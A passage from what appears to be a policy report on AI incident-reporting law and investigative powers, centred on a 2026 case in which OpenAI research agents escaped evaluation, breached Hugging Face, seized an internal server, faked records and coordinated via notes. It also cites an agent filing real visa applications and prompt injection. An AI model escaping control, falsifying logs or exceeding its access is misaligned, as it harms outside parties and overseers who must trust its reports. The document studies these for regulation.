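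All seven questions concern the agents or the test. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise spread, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The 18-day period excluded the warnings in May and the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July. It included 27 June, when staff let the evaluation continue, but the investigators had agreed not to judge that decision.

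The inquiry was substantial within those limits. OpenAI extended the planned two days on its premises to six. It provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The inquiry corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motives and revealed the faked records. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, and they reported its limits openly.

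Still, OpenAI controlled the evidence. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it themselves or run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they describe. They had too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

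OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were accused of sharing confidential material with independent evaluators. One of the three had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give employees who handle the next voluntary inquiry a reason to share less. A legal duty to provide evidence could protect those employees, because they would be complying with the law instead of judging how much their employer allowed them to share.

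### The attorney general's investigation and lawsuit

State attorneys general could act without a report under an AI law. In early August, fifteen of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the intrusion. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their letter as saying that the company may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law.

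The officials relied largely on public accounts, and at least one made a basic error. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but the company had kept it for internal research. A compulsory notice identifying the model and its use would have prevented that mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further in three steps.

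| Date | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Announces an investigation | General authority to enforce state law, including consumer protection |
| 30 September | Serves a subpoena for details of model security and risks | Investigative powers that do not depend on SB 53 |
| 16 November | Sues the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |

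Bonta also had a connection to OpenAI that he lacks with most developers. He had approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

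The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety while knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges that the company's conduct is a nuisance because it endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public, and so interferes with rights the whole community shares. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports.

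Neither claim fits the incident well. A deception claim depends partly on what the company told the public, so a developer that promised less about safety would be less vulnerable to one. The nuisance claim requires the court to treat an attack on one company as evidence of a danger to everyone. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI should have reported the warnings in May and June.

Bonta is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation would give a far higher figure, but the court orders probably matter more than the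 money.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. It had publicly disclosed 27. If that is right, official pressure revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had, though OpenAI might say that many were too minor to publish.

The subpoena does not seem to have produced everything the state wanted. According to the complaint, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. This is one side's account in a pending case, but it suggests that even a formal demand may produce little information quickly when the company expects a lawsuit.

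Notice and investigation were separate in this case, as they would be under a law with two thresholds, but not by design. The state learned of the breach because the victim was vigilant and OpenAI chose to disclose it, and it could compel evidence only because older laws happened to give Bonta that power. Ten weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the subpoena. No official had a duty to decide in July whether the case was serious enough to investigate, and no rule set the criteria for that decision.

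### Proposals to change California's law

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

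This wording clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" might extend it to a failed attempt. Whether it covers the events of June, when agents took over one of OpenAI's own servers, is less clear. The focus on third parties would exclude many of the internal failures that make the best early warnings. Officials would also learn little from a monitoring duty unless the developer had to report what it found.

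Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objected that new duties could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself had used a similar argument a year earlier. The objection has some force against continuous monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but much less against a short notice that a developer sends only when something has gone wrong.

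A spokesperson for the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This is generally sensible, since officials learn nothing about a company's models from a stolen laptop. In the Hugging Face incident, however, the models carried out the attack. A legislature could require reports of attacks by a developer's models and leave ordinary attacks on the developer to existing cybersecurity law.

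Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The text the legislature passed largely supports his claim. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The event could be a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls.

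The agents' escape fits both descriptions, so the bill would probably have required a report of the breach, and perhaps of the server takeover in early July as well. OpenAI could have argued that the escape only revealed an existing risk, and that stealing data about a test did not make a critical harm more likely. That argument would have been hard to defend after the company had called the incident a "warning shot".

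Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes the larger and more speculative claim that SB 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents by requiring outside audits and further safety measures. An annual audit might well have missed a flaw in the package server that the server's maker did not know about, but an auditor could have asked who reads the alerts and who has authority to stop an evaluation.

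SB 1047 would also have required developers to send incident reports to the attorney general, who could have sued them over the same events. OpenAI's lawyers would then have had good reason to examine every sentence of a notice before the company sent it, even though officials needed it within three days.

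## Defining events to report before anyone is harmed

California did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach largely because nobody was injured. A legislature that removes the injury condition needs some other way to separate serious events from trivial ones. It could list the events that must be reported, or it could require a report whenever a model crosses a defined boundary, an event undermines the developer's safety claims, or a company fears that something grave may happen.

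### Listing the events

Two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives list the events that developers must report. The FRONTIER bill (H.R. 9925) sets a 72-hour deadline and uses California's four entries, but drops the injury condition from those on model weights and loss of control. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting bill (H.R. 9477) has a longer list and gives developers seven days to report from when they know or reasonably believe that a listed event has occurred.

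The FRONTIER bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but by September the U.S. House of Representatives had recorded no action on it since July.

| Event, with no injury | FRONTIER bill | AI Incident Reporting bill |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Report | Report |
| A thief tries to copy them and fails | No report | Report, if the attempt had a credible prospect of success |
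| Staff leave the weights on a public server for a day, and nobody finds them | No report | Probably report, under the near-miss clause |
| A model openly tries to resist being shut down and fails | Probably no report | Report |
| Testers find that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon | No report | Report, if this could pose a serious risk to public safety |

The FRONTIER bill's entry on weights is the most precise in either list. It would cover some trivial events, such as an engineer opening a weights file a week after their access permission expired. But the developer could describe that in two sentences, and an official could close the case quickly.

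The bill's entry on loss of control is much vaguer because the bill does not define the term. One developer might think it has lost control only when it cannot shut a model down, while another might count any case of an agent ignoring an instruction. The bill's section on rulemaking lets officials set the format of reports and raise the computing threshold, but it does not mention defining loss of control.

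The AI Incident Reporting bill would require developers to report signs that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain access it should not have. This is clearer than "loss of control", but the bill sets no minimum level of seriousness. A coding agent that finds one command blocked and tries another is arguably getting round a safeguard, and a widely used agent might do that thousands of times a day.

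Three of the bill's categories concern what a model can do, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Reports in these categories could give officials their earliest warning, since a model has a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it. But the seven-day deadline starts when reportable activity "has occurred", and an ability has no clear date of occurrence. If testers get the same alarming result in March and again in April, the developer cannot tell from the text whether to report it twice. Evaluation results would fit better in a separate report that developers file before they release a model or start using it internally.

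The category on automated AI research has a different flaw. It applies only if the model shows this ability "when unprompted". Developers normally tell agents what to research, so a model that did most of a laboratory's work on request might never meet this condition.

The Secretary of Commerce could fix some of these problems. The bill would require guidelines within 180 days and direct the Secretary to minimise ambiguity and duplication in any regulations. The Secretary could also add categories by rulemaking, which would help when models misbehave in ways Congress did not foresee.

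### Defining a boundary

A boundary applies however the model crosses it, whereas a list of dangerous behaviours can become out of date. Three US federal agencies took the boundary approach in October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It refers to advanced AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. Reporting is one of the five stages it covers, but all ten of its practices are voluntary, as Townsend (2026) notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

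A control incident, under this guidance, has three elements:

- an agent takes significant actions;
- neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it to take them;
- the actions compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight.

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies distinguish it from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system is its source, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both kinds of incident, but one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

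*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to a case Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The case fits the definition well because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government service. A list of attacks and deceptions might miss the case, since the model had no evident hostile aim and nobody had hacked it.

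The word "significant" is the definition's weak point. The agencies suggest that severity depends on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave severity scores to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria for now. That is reasonable in voluntary guidance, but in a law it would let each developer choose its own notification threshold. The definition also covers "implicit" policies, so a developer and an official could disagree about whether a rule existed.

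NIST is still working on this area. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report's priorities for future work include updating incident-response guidelines and improving the sharing of incident information.

Excluding attackers causes a larger problem for a reporting law. If someone hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as following instructions, so they don't class the attack as primarily a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. Hoefer defends the distinction because a hijacked agent and one that takes an unauthorised action unprompted have failed in different ways. Engineers need to know which happened, but officials may need to warn other companies in either case, and after three days a developer may not know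 whether an attacker was involved. A law should therefore require developers to report the unauthorised action and leave its cause for later.

The agencies define a control near miss as an occurrence that caused no control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Suppose engineers discover that a test environment had an open internet connection for three weeks and that no agent used it. This is probably a near miss, because an escape was foreseeable. Reporting it would also be useful, since other developers may have made the same mistake. But almost any security flaw near a capable agent creates a foreseeable risk. Limiting the definition to imminent risks would reduce the number of reports but might exclude the open connection.

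The White House has made a broader but less detailed demand. According to Hoefer, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. Users jailbreak popular models constantly, so immediate disclosure would be unworkable unless Michael's process defines which incidents count. The announcement created no statutory duty to report, but companies that want to stay on good terms with the government have a strong reason to comply.

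### Tying reports to safety claims

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers define much of what counts as an incident before anything goes wrong. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case". This is a type of safety case, which is a structured argument that uses evidence to support specific claims about why a system is acceptably safe. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens one of those claims.

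A developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. It might support this claim with an experiment in which people were no better at finding software flaws with the model than without it. If the developer later finds the model guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation, the claim is false and the event is reportable, even if the attack causes no power cut.

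Ortega developed the rule partly in response to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead" to death or another listed harm. That definition includes near misses but gives staff no procedure for deciding what counts. A developer's incident team might learn that someone plans to use its model to overload a water plant's computers with traffic. Without a water engineer on call, the team may be unable to judge whether serious harm is plausible. Comparing the event with a written claim should be easier.

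American rules for other dangerous technologies also require reports of failed safeguards. Laboratories report the escape of certain genetically engineered organisms from containment, even if the escape was very unlikely to make anyone ill. In 2024, a nuclear operator reported that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

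The rule could also cover events that nobody thought to list. Before May 2026, few legislators would have listed "agents leaving notes for one another on a package server" as a reportable event. But if OpenAI had claimed that agents in separate training runs could not communicate, those notes would have disproved the claim.

A developer can reduce its duty to report by making fewer claims. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that officials review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". This closes the gap but makes the threshold vaguer, because many events could slightly weaken such a broad claim.

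Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence must be. Probability theory shows why this matters. An event weakens a claim if it is more likely to happen when the claim is false than when it is true. The odds that the claim is true fall by the same ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(event if the claim is true) / P(event if the claim is false).

Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident that agents cannot leave a test environment, which is odds of 19 to 1.

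| How much likelier the event is if the claim is false | Confidence in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 94.5 per cent |
| 2 times | 90.5 per cent |
| 20 times | 49 per cent |

The figures are invented, but all three events weaken the claim, so a literal reading would require a report for each. Even an odd log entry could require one. Developers cannot calculate such ratios precisely, so a law would need a standard in words. It could require a report when an event would lead a reasonable reviewer to withdraw or rewrite the claim.

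The EU's Code of Practice already uses a similar test for near misses. A signatory must reassess its model after a near miss if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). This is a better standard than "weakens", but the developer both holds the evidence and decides whether the standard is met.

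The proposal depends on the developer having written a detailed safety case before the incident. Ortega limits it to publicly released models but notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too. Without that extension, the proposal would have missed most of what happened at OpenAI, because the main model involved was an unreleased research model.

### Reporting on concern alone

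According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea's guidelines for AI in finance ask financial companies to report immediately to their supervisor when an AI incident that risks growing into a systemic problem "has occurred or may occur". For example, a bank might discover that its trading agents, and probably those of its competitors, would all sell at once after a certain kind of false news report. The bank should report this even if no agent has sold anything yet.

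This rule sets a low standard of certainty and a high standard of severity, which is sensible when a missed warning would do far more harm than a needless notice. The severity requirement excludes most test results and routine failures, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong interest rate, because they do not threaten the financial system.

Under the rule, the company must judge whether an incident might occur and whether it could become systemic. Schwab and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in saying that the company makes no intervening judgement, which is their reason for considering the rule more demanding than the EU's on near misses.

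The rule has no fixed deadline and no penalty. South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC, 2026) describes the guidelines, which took effect on 22 June, as self-regulatory and lets companies decide how to apply them. They may still have some force because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, a bank deals with its supervisor regularly and can expect questions if it ignores guidance. Most AI developers have no such relationship with a regulator. The guidelines do not cover developers, though in the summer of 2026 South Korea was consulting on a separate notification for operators of the most powerful models.

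A duty to report based on concern would be hard to apply to frontier developers. Most of them already believe that their technology could cause a catastrophe, so a duty to report harm that "may occur" needs to be tied to new facts about a particular model. Such a duty also fails when staff are not worried enough. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop an evaluation whose agents had taken over an internal server. A duty based on their concern would have produced no report, but a rule requiring one whenever agents seize administrator rights would have applied regardless of what staff thought.

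A developer's concern works better as a supplement to a list of reportable events. Rules could require developers to report the listed events and protect developers that choose to report anything else that worries them.

### Safety tests and internal use

The four approaches also differ in how they treat safety tests. Developers need some exemption from reporting, or they would test less, but exempting everything that happens in a test would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face. Three hypothetical cases show which events each rule covers. South Korea's guidelines are left out of the comparison because they do not apply to developers.

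| Rule | A test tempts a model to lie, and it lies | During a hacking test, a model falsifies logs to deceive staff | During a hacking test, a model enters another company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER bill | No report | Report, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Report, if this is a loss of control |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | Probably no report, if the model is unreleased | Report | Report |
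| Federal guidance | Unclear | Control incident, if significant | Control incident |
| Ortega's proposal | Report, if the model is public and the lie weakens a claim | The same | The same |

The exemption in the AI Incident Reporting bill has three conditions. The evaluation alone must have elicited the behaviour, the model must not be "in production deployment", and the behaviour must not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. The last condition nearly cancels the exemption, because developers run these tests to learn how a model will act in deployment. The results of a realistic test are evidence about deployment, so the developer must report them. This leaves the exemption covering only unrealistic tests, whose results are of little interest.

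The condition about deployment is also ambiguous. It could refer to the copy under test or to the model in general. On the second reading, a developer that retested a commercial model and caught it lying would always have to report, which might discourage retesting.

The federal guidance has no exemption for tests, but it excludes some of them by requiring that nobody instructed the action. If testers tell an agent to attack a dummy server, the attack is not a control incident. The guidance is less clear about tests in which the testers forbid an action and then tempt the agent to take it, since the agent breaks a rule that the testers expected it to break.

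A better exemption would free developers from reporting behaviour that a test was meant to provoke, provided that its effects stayed inside the environment built for that test. The exemption would no longer apply once an agent reached anything outside that environment, whatever the purpose of the test.

The FRONTIER bill covers models used internally before release, because each notice must state whether the incident involved internal use. However, the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a new model escapes during its first training run, before it passes that figure, the developer could argue that it is not yet a frontier model. Later training of an existing model counts towards the total, so this gap mainly affects models trained from scratch.

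The AI Incident Reporting bill covers models that meet thresholds set by the Secretary, which may be based on capability. A developer may not know what an unfinished model can do, and therefore whether the bill covers it. The federal guidance avoids this problem by including development, evaluation and use from the start. A law could do the same by covering any model that the developer intends to train past the threshold.

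### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

GovAI cited the events of 2026 to argue that reporting should cover near misses and incidents that occur before a model's release. That year, agents broke out of test environments, entered other companies' systems and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The public learned of such incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the developers' own disclosures. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, and GovAI concluded from these events that the laws had important gaps.

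The argument is persuasive for training and evaluation, where those incidents happened. Schwab and colleagues cite similar findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during ten evaluation runs. A law that covered only released models could miss incidents like these.

Most of the evidence on near-miss reporting comes from other industries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, and that the Basel II banking rules treat data on near misses as part of managing risk. AI has few comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, which include the EU but not the United States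 or China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Critics can reply that tests often fail. Nineteen events in ten runs is nearly two per run, and a large developer runs far more than ten evaluations. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that automated monitoring already produces many alerts that people must check by hand, and that this burden may grow as AI systems grow. The Frontier Model Forum wants "actionable information" to reach the right people promptly, but an official can do little with a report that a model misbehaved in a sealed test.

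Careful drafting can answer most of this objection. The exemption for contained tests would remove the largest group of routine failures. A near-miss clause could follow the aviation rules on collision alerts and apply only when the last remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented a listed event. A developer with three barriers would report an agent that got past two and was stopped by the third, but not one stopped by the first. Companies would have to identify their final safeguard in advance, since it is easy to claim afterwards that another one would have held.

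The law also needs a rule for counting repeated events. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Counting each agent on OpenAI's July message board separately would have meant about 1,200 notices, while counting by common cause would have meant one or two. Grouping by cause is better for a first notice, and the developer could update the number of agents later. A company might be tempted to group unrelated failures together, but officials would at least know from the notice where to ask questions.

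Minor near misses could go into the quarterly risk summaries that large developers already send to California. Officials would receive a table of these incidents and could look for patterns without opening a case for each one.

The duty to report should start when the developer has the facts, whether they came from monitoring software, an engineer or a customer. A legislature should not reduce the number of reports by tying the duty to automated alerts. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

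### One clause with and without injury

California's entry on loss of control covers "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." The FRONTIER bill drops "causing death or bodily injury," which makes many more events reportable but also makes reporting depend more on "loss of control," an undefined term. The term's vagueness rarely matters in California's version because the injury condition already excludes most events. Under the bill, almost every case depends on how the developer interprets the term.

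A definition could combine the federal agencies' boundary with the limits described above:

> Loss of control of a frontier model means the model takes an action that neither its developer nor a legitimate user permitted and that (a) reaches a system or account outside the boundary the developer set for the task; (b) disables or evades a control the developer uses to monitor or stop the model; or (c) causes death or bodily injury. An attempt counts if only the last remaining safeguard, or chance, prevented one of these results. An action does not count if the developer designed a test to elicit it and its effects stayed inside the environment built for that test. Actions with a common cause count as one event.

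| Event | With the injury condition | Without it | With the new definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's scheduling agent ignores its limits, and a patient is injured | Report | Report | Report |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | No report | Report | Report |
| Agents in a training run break through to the internet | No report | Probably report | Report |
| A model files real visa applications instead of practice ones | No report | Unclear | Report |
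| The final safeguard stops a model's escape | No report | Unclear | Report |
| Hidden text on a web page makes a developer's own agent send files to an outside server | No report | Unclear | Report |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's folder after being told not to | No report | Unclear | No report |
| A model misbehaves in a test designed to provoke it, with no outside effects | No report | Probably no report | No report |

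Deleting the injury condition leaves four of the eight cases unclear. The definition settles all four and excludes one. It also keeps injury as one of three ways to meet the threshold, rather than a requirement for every event. This matters in the hospital case, where the agent broke a customer's limits but may not have crossed any boundary set by the developer.

Some doubtful cases would remain. Part (a) would cover coding agents that slip out of the restricted area a developer sets up on customers' computers, which might happen often. Because the rule groups events by cause, the developer would send one notice for each flaw, not one for each customer. Developers could also set very loose boundaries so that agents rarely crossed them. Officials could discourage this by asking each developer to describe its boundaries in the safety framework it already publishes.

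Removing the injury condition also makes the 24-hour rule for imminent danger more useful, because California's version covers a loss of control only after someone has been hurt. If an escaped agent were breaking into a hospital's network, the FRONTIER bill would require the developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the danger, while there might still be time to disconnect the hospital's systems.

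If a legislature found the new definition too broad, it could limit reporting to events that affect someone outside the company, even if no one is injured. That would reduce the number of reports and still cover the attack on Hugging Face and the visa applications. But it would exclude the takeover of OpenAI's own server in June, which happened more than a week before the agents reached Hugging Face.

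## What unlocks an investigation and which powers follow

After a developer reports an incident, officials might phone with a question, demand thousands of documents or order the company to switch off a model. The burden on the developer varies so much across these powers that a single investigation threshold is unlikely to suit them all.

### Powers from mildest to strongest

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal servers. If officials had known about it and had held a full range of powers, they could have used six:

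1. Follow-up questions. An official asks whether the evaluation is still running and which models are taking part. The developer can answer in an hour or two.
2. A preservation order. The developer must keep its logs, its transcripts and the exact version of the model, but does not hand anything over.
3. A demand for documents. The developer must produce the agents' transcripts and the staff messages about the alert. Lawyers review them first, and officials have to protect any trade secrets.
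4. Compelled testimony. The on-call staff explain under oath why they let the evaluation continue. Written records often show a decision without the reasons for it.
5. Access to the model. Investigators run the model themselves to see whether it attacks again, which METR and Redwood could not do in their voluntary inquiry.
6. Suspension. The developer must stop training, releasing or using the model.

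The order is approximate, since running a model for a week might disturb a company less than questioning twenty of its engineers.

Ortega proposes "intelligence-gathering" authority that would give investigators access to both documents and the model. They would mostly use black-box access, giving the model inputs and studying its outputs, with some white-box access to its internal workings. Ortega notes that no current tool can reliably explain why a model produced a particular output, so white-box access would mainly speed up the black-box tests.

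Suspending a model can protect the public, but it does not show what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that lawmakers who conflate incident reporting with incident response may create mechanisms that do neither job well. Officials who can do little more than receive notices and suspend models may be tempted to use suspension to get answers.

### Who holds which powers

| Power | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | FRONTIER bill |
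|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Officials may ask, but the AI laws do not require an answer | The Commission can require an answer if it needs the information to assess compliance | Officials may ask, and could require more detail in reports by regulation |
| Preservation order | None in the AI laws | None in Articles 91 to 93 | None |
| Demand for documents | Attorneys general only, under older laws, to look into a possible breach of those laws | The Commission, on the same condition as for questions | Audit and assessment reports on request, with supporting materials only for "very large" developers |
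| Compelled testimony | Attorneys general only, on the same condition as for documents | None in Articles 91 to 93 | None |
| Access to the model | None for officials | The AI Office, if documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk | Only through a licensed assessor, for "very large" developers, including after a critical safety incident |
| Suspension | Only by court order, under older laws | The Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |

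The three states share a column because their AI laws add almost no investigative powers. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lets only the attorney general sue for penalties. It has no provisions on how the attorney general or the state's emergency office would obtain evidence.

The states differ more in who learns of an incident. Illinois developers must notify the attorney general directly, so the official with subpoena powers under consumer law learns of an incident within 72 hours. In California, the emergency office decides whether to pass a notice on. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* requires the new office to consider sending notices to the attorney general. It also lists factors the office may weigh before sharing a notice with any public body, such as the incident's severity and any continuing risk.

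New York's office may gain more power over time. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as having broad authority to make rules and enforce the law. According to Davis Polk, the office shares enforcement against large developers with the attorney general. The department can already subpoena banks and insurers, but it is unclear whether it could use those powers against an AI developer.

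The European Commission has the widest powers in the table. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand any information it needs to assess a developer's compliance, without citing an incident. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model and ask for access to its source code. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists is one ground for doing so.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if it considers the measure necessary and appropriate. Oddly, the milder measure has the more specific test, although the general EU principle of proportionality applies to both. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

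### Illinois audits as a source of evidence

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law, as passed by the General Assembly, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An audit could therefore examine who read an alert and whether they followed the written procedure.

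The state will see less than the auditor because it receives only a redacted copy of the report, even if it requests the report. The law exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public disclosure, but gives officials no way to demand one. According to Skadden, the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, so the attorney general could seek the full version in a later lawsuit.

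Audits are also slow. An auditor who visits in December may learn of a February incident ten months later, when the developer may have already deleted its logs. The developer can forbid the auditor from copying material or taking notes. An annual audit can show that a company's procedures do not work, but it cannot replace an investigation of a particular event.

### Three rules for opening an investigation

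Legislators could open the stronger powers after serious harm, after an event that could have led to serious harm, or at any time.

Realised harm is the easiest ground to defend for opening an investigation, because the developer can predict when investigators will come and a hostile official cannot invent a casualty. This threshold also directs scarce investigators to the cases the public most wants explained. It works particularly well for deaths, because nobody has to estimate the harm and an inquiry can begin the same day.

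But this rule would have given officials no power to investigate the Hugging Face breach. It also works less well for financial losses than for deaths, because a large loss can take months to add up. If a legislature lowered the loss threshold, routine fraud and software failures would qualify, but a model's escape that caused no financial loss still would not.

A rule based on potential severity would cover such an escape. GovAI favours this approach and recommends independent investigations of "sufficiently serious incidents and near misses". The objection is that officials must judge what might have happened, and with enough speculation they can connect almost any software flaw to a catastrophe.

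One way to guide that judgement is to count how many more safeguards would have had to fail before someone was hurt. When the agents reached Hugging Face, no safeguard at OpenAI was stopping them, and the company did not know where they were. The same agents could have entered a hospital's network without OpenAI noticing. By contrast, several safeguards would have to fail before an agent that tries a forbidden command inside a sealed test could hurt anyone. The nuclear regulator uses the same idea, with better data, to estimate the probability of core damage. Someone investigating an AI incident could not calculate a probability, but could list the remaining safeguards in a written finding that a court could check.

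Standing powers let officials investigate without first showing that an incident met a threshold. They can act on a rumour, question a company that has reported nothing, or compare how several developers handle the same flaw. A developer cannot let its logs expire while it disputes in court whether an event was serious enough. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act works this way, and the subpoenas in the AI Incident Reporting bill would too.

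The first objection to standing powers, that the threat of a subpoena makes notices less candid, depends partly on how officials use those powers. NRC inspectors can examine a nuclear plant's records at any time, so the operator gains little by making an incident sound harmless. If officials demanded documents mostly after receiving a notice, developers would have more reason to fear reporting.

The second risk is political misuse, which matters more in an industry with so few companies. In *Media Matters for America v. FTC* (2025), a federal judge temporarily blocked a Federal Trade Commission demand for documents from a liberal media watchdog, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. The group had to pay for a lawsuit to get that protection. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring each demand to state its purpose in writing, as Article 91 does, and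 by letting recipients challenge it quickly in court.

The best rule depends on the power. Under the first section's formula, a power that does less harm when used needlessly has a lower threshold. If a miss costs 500 units after a notice has arrived, the thresholds might be:

| Power | Cost of using it needlessly | Probability of serious danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | 5 | 1 per cent |
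| Demand for documents | 100 | 17 per cent |
| Full investigation | 250 | 33 per cent |

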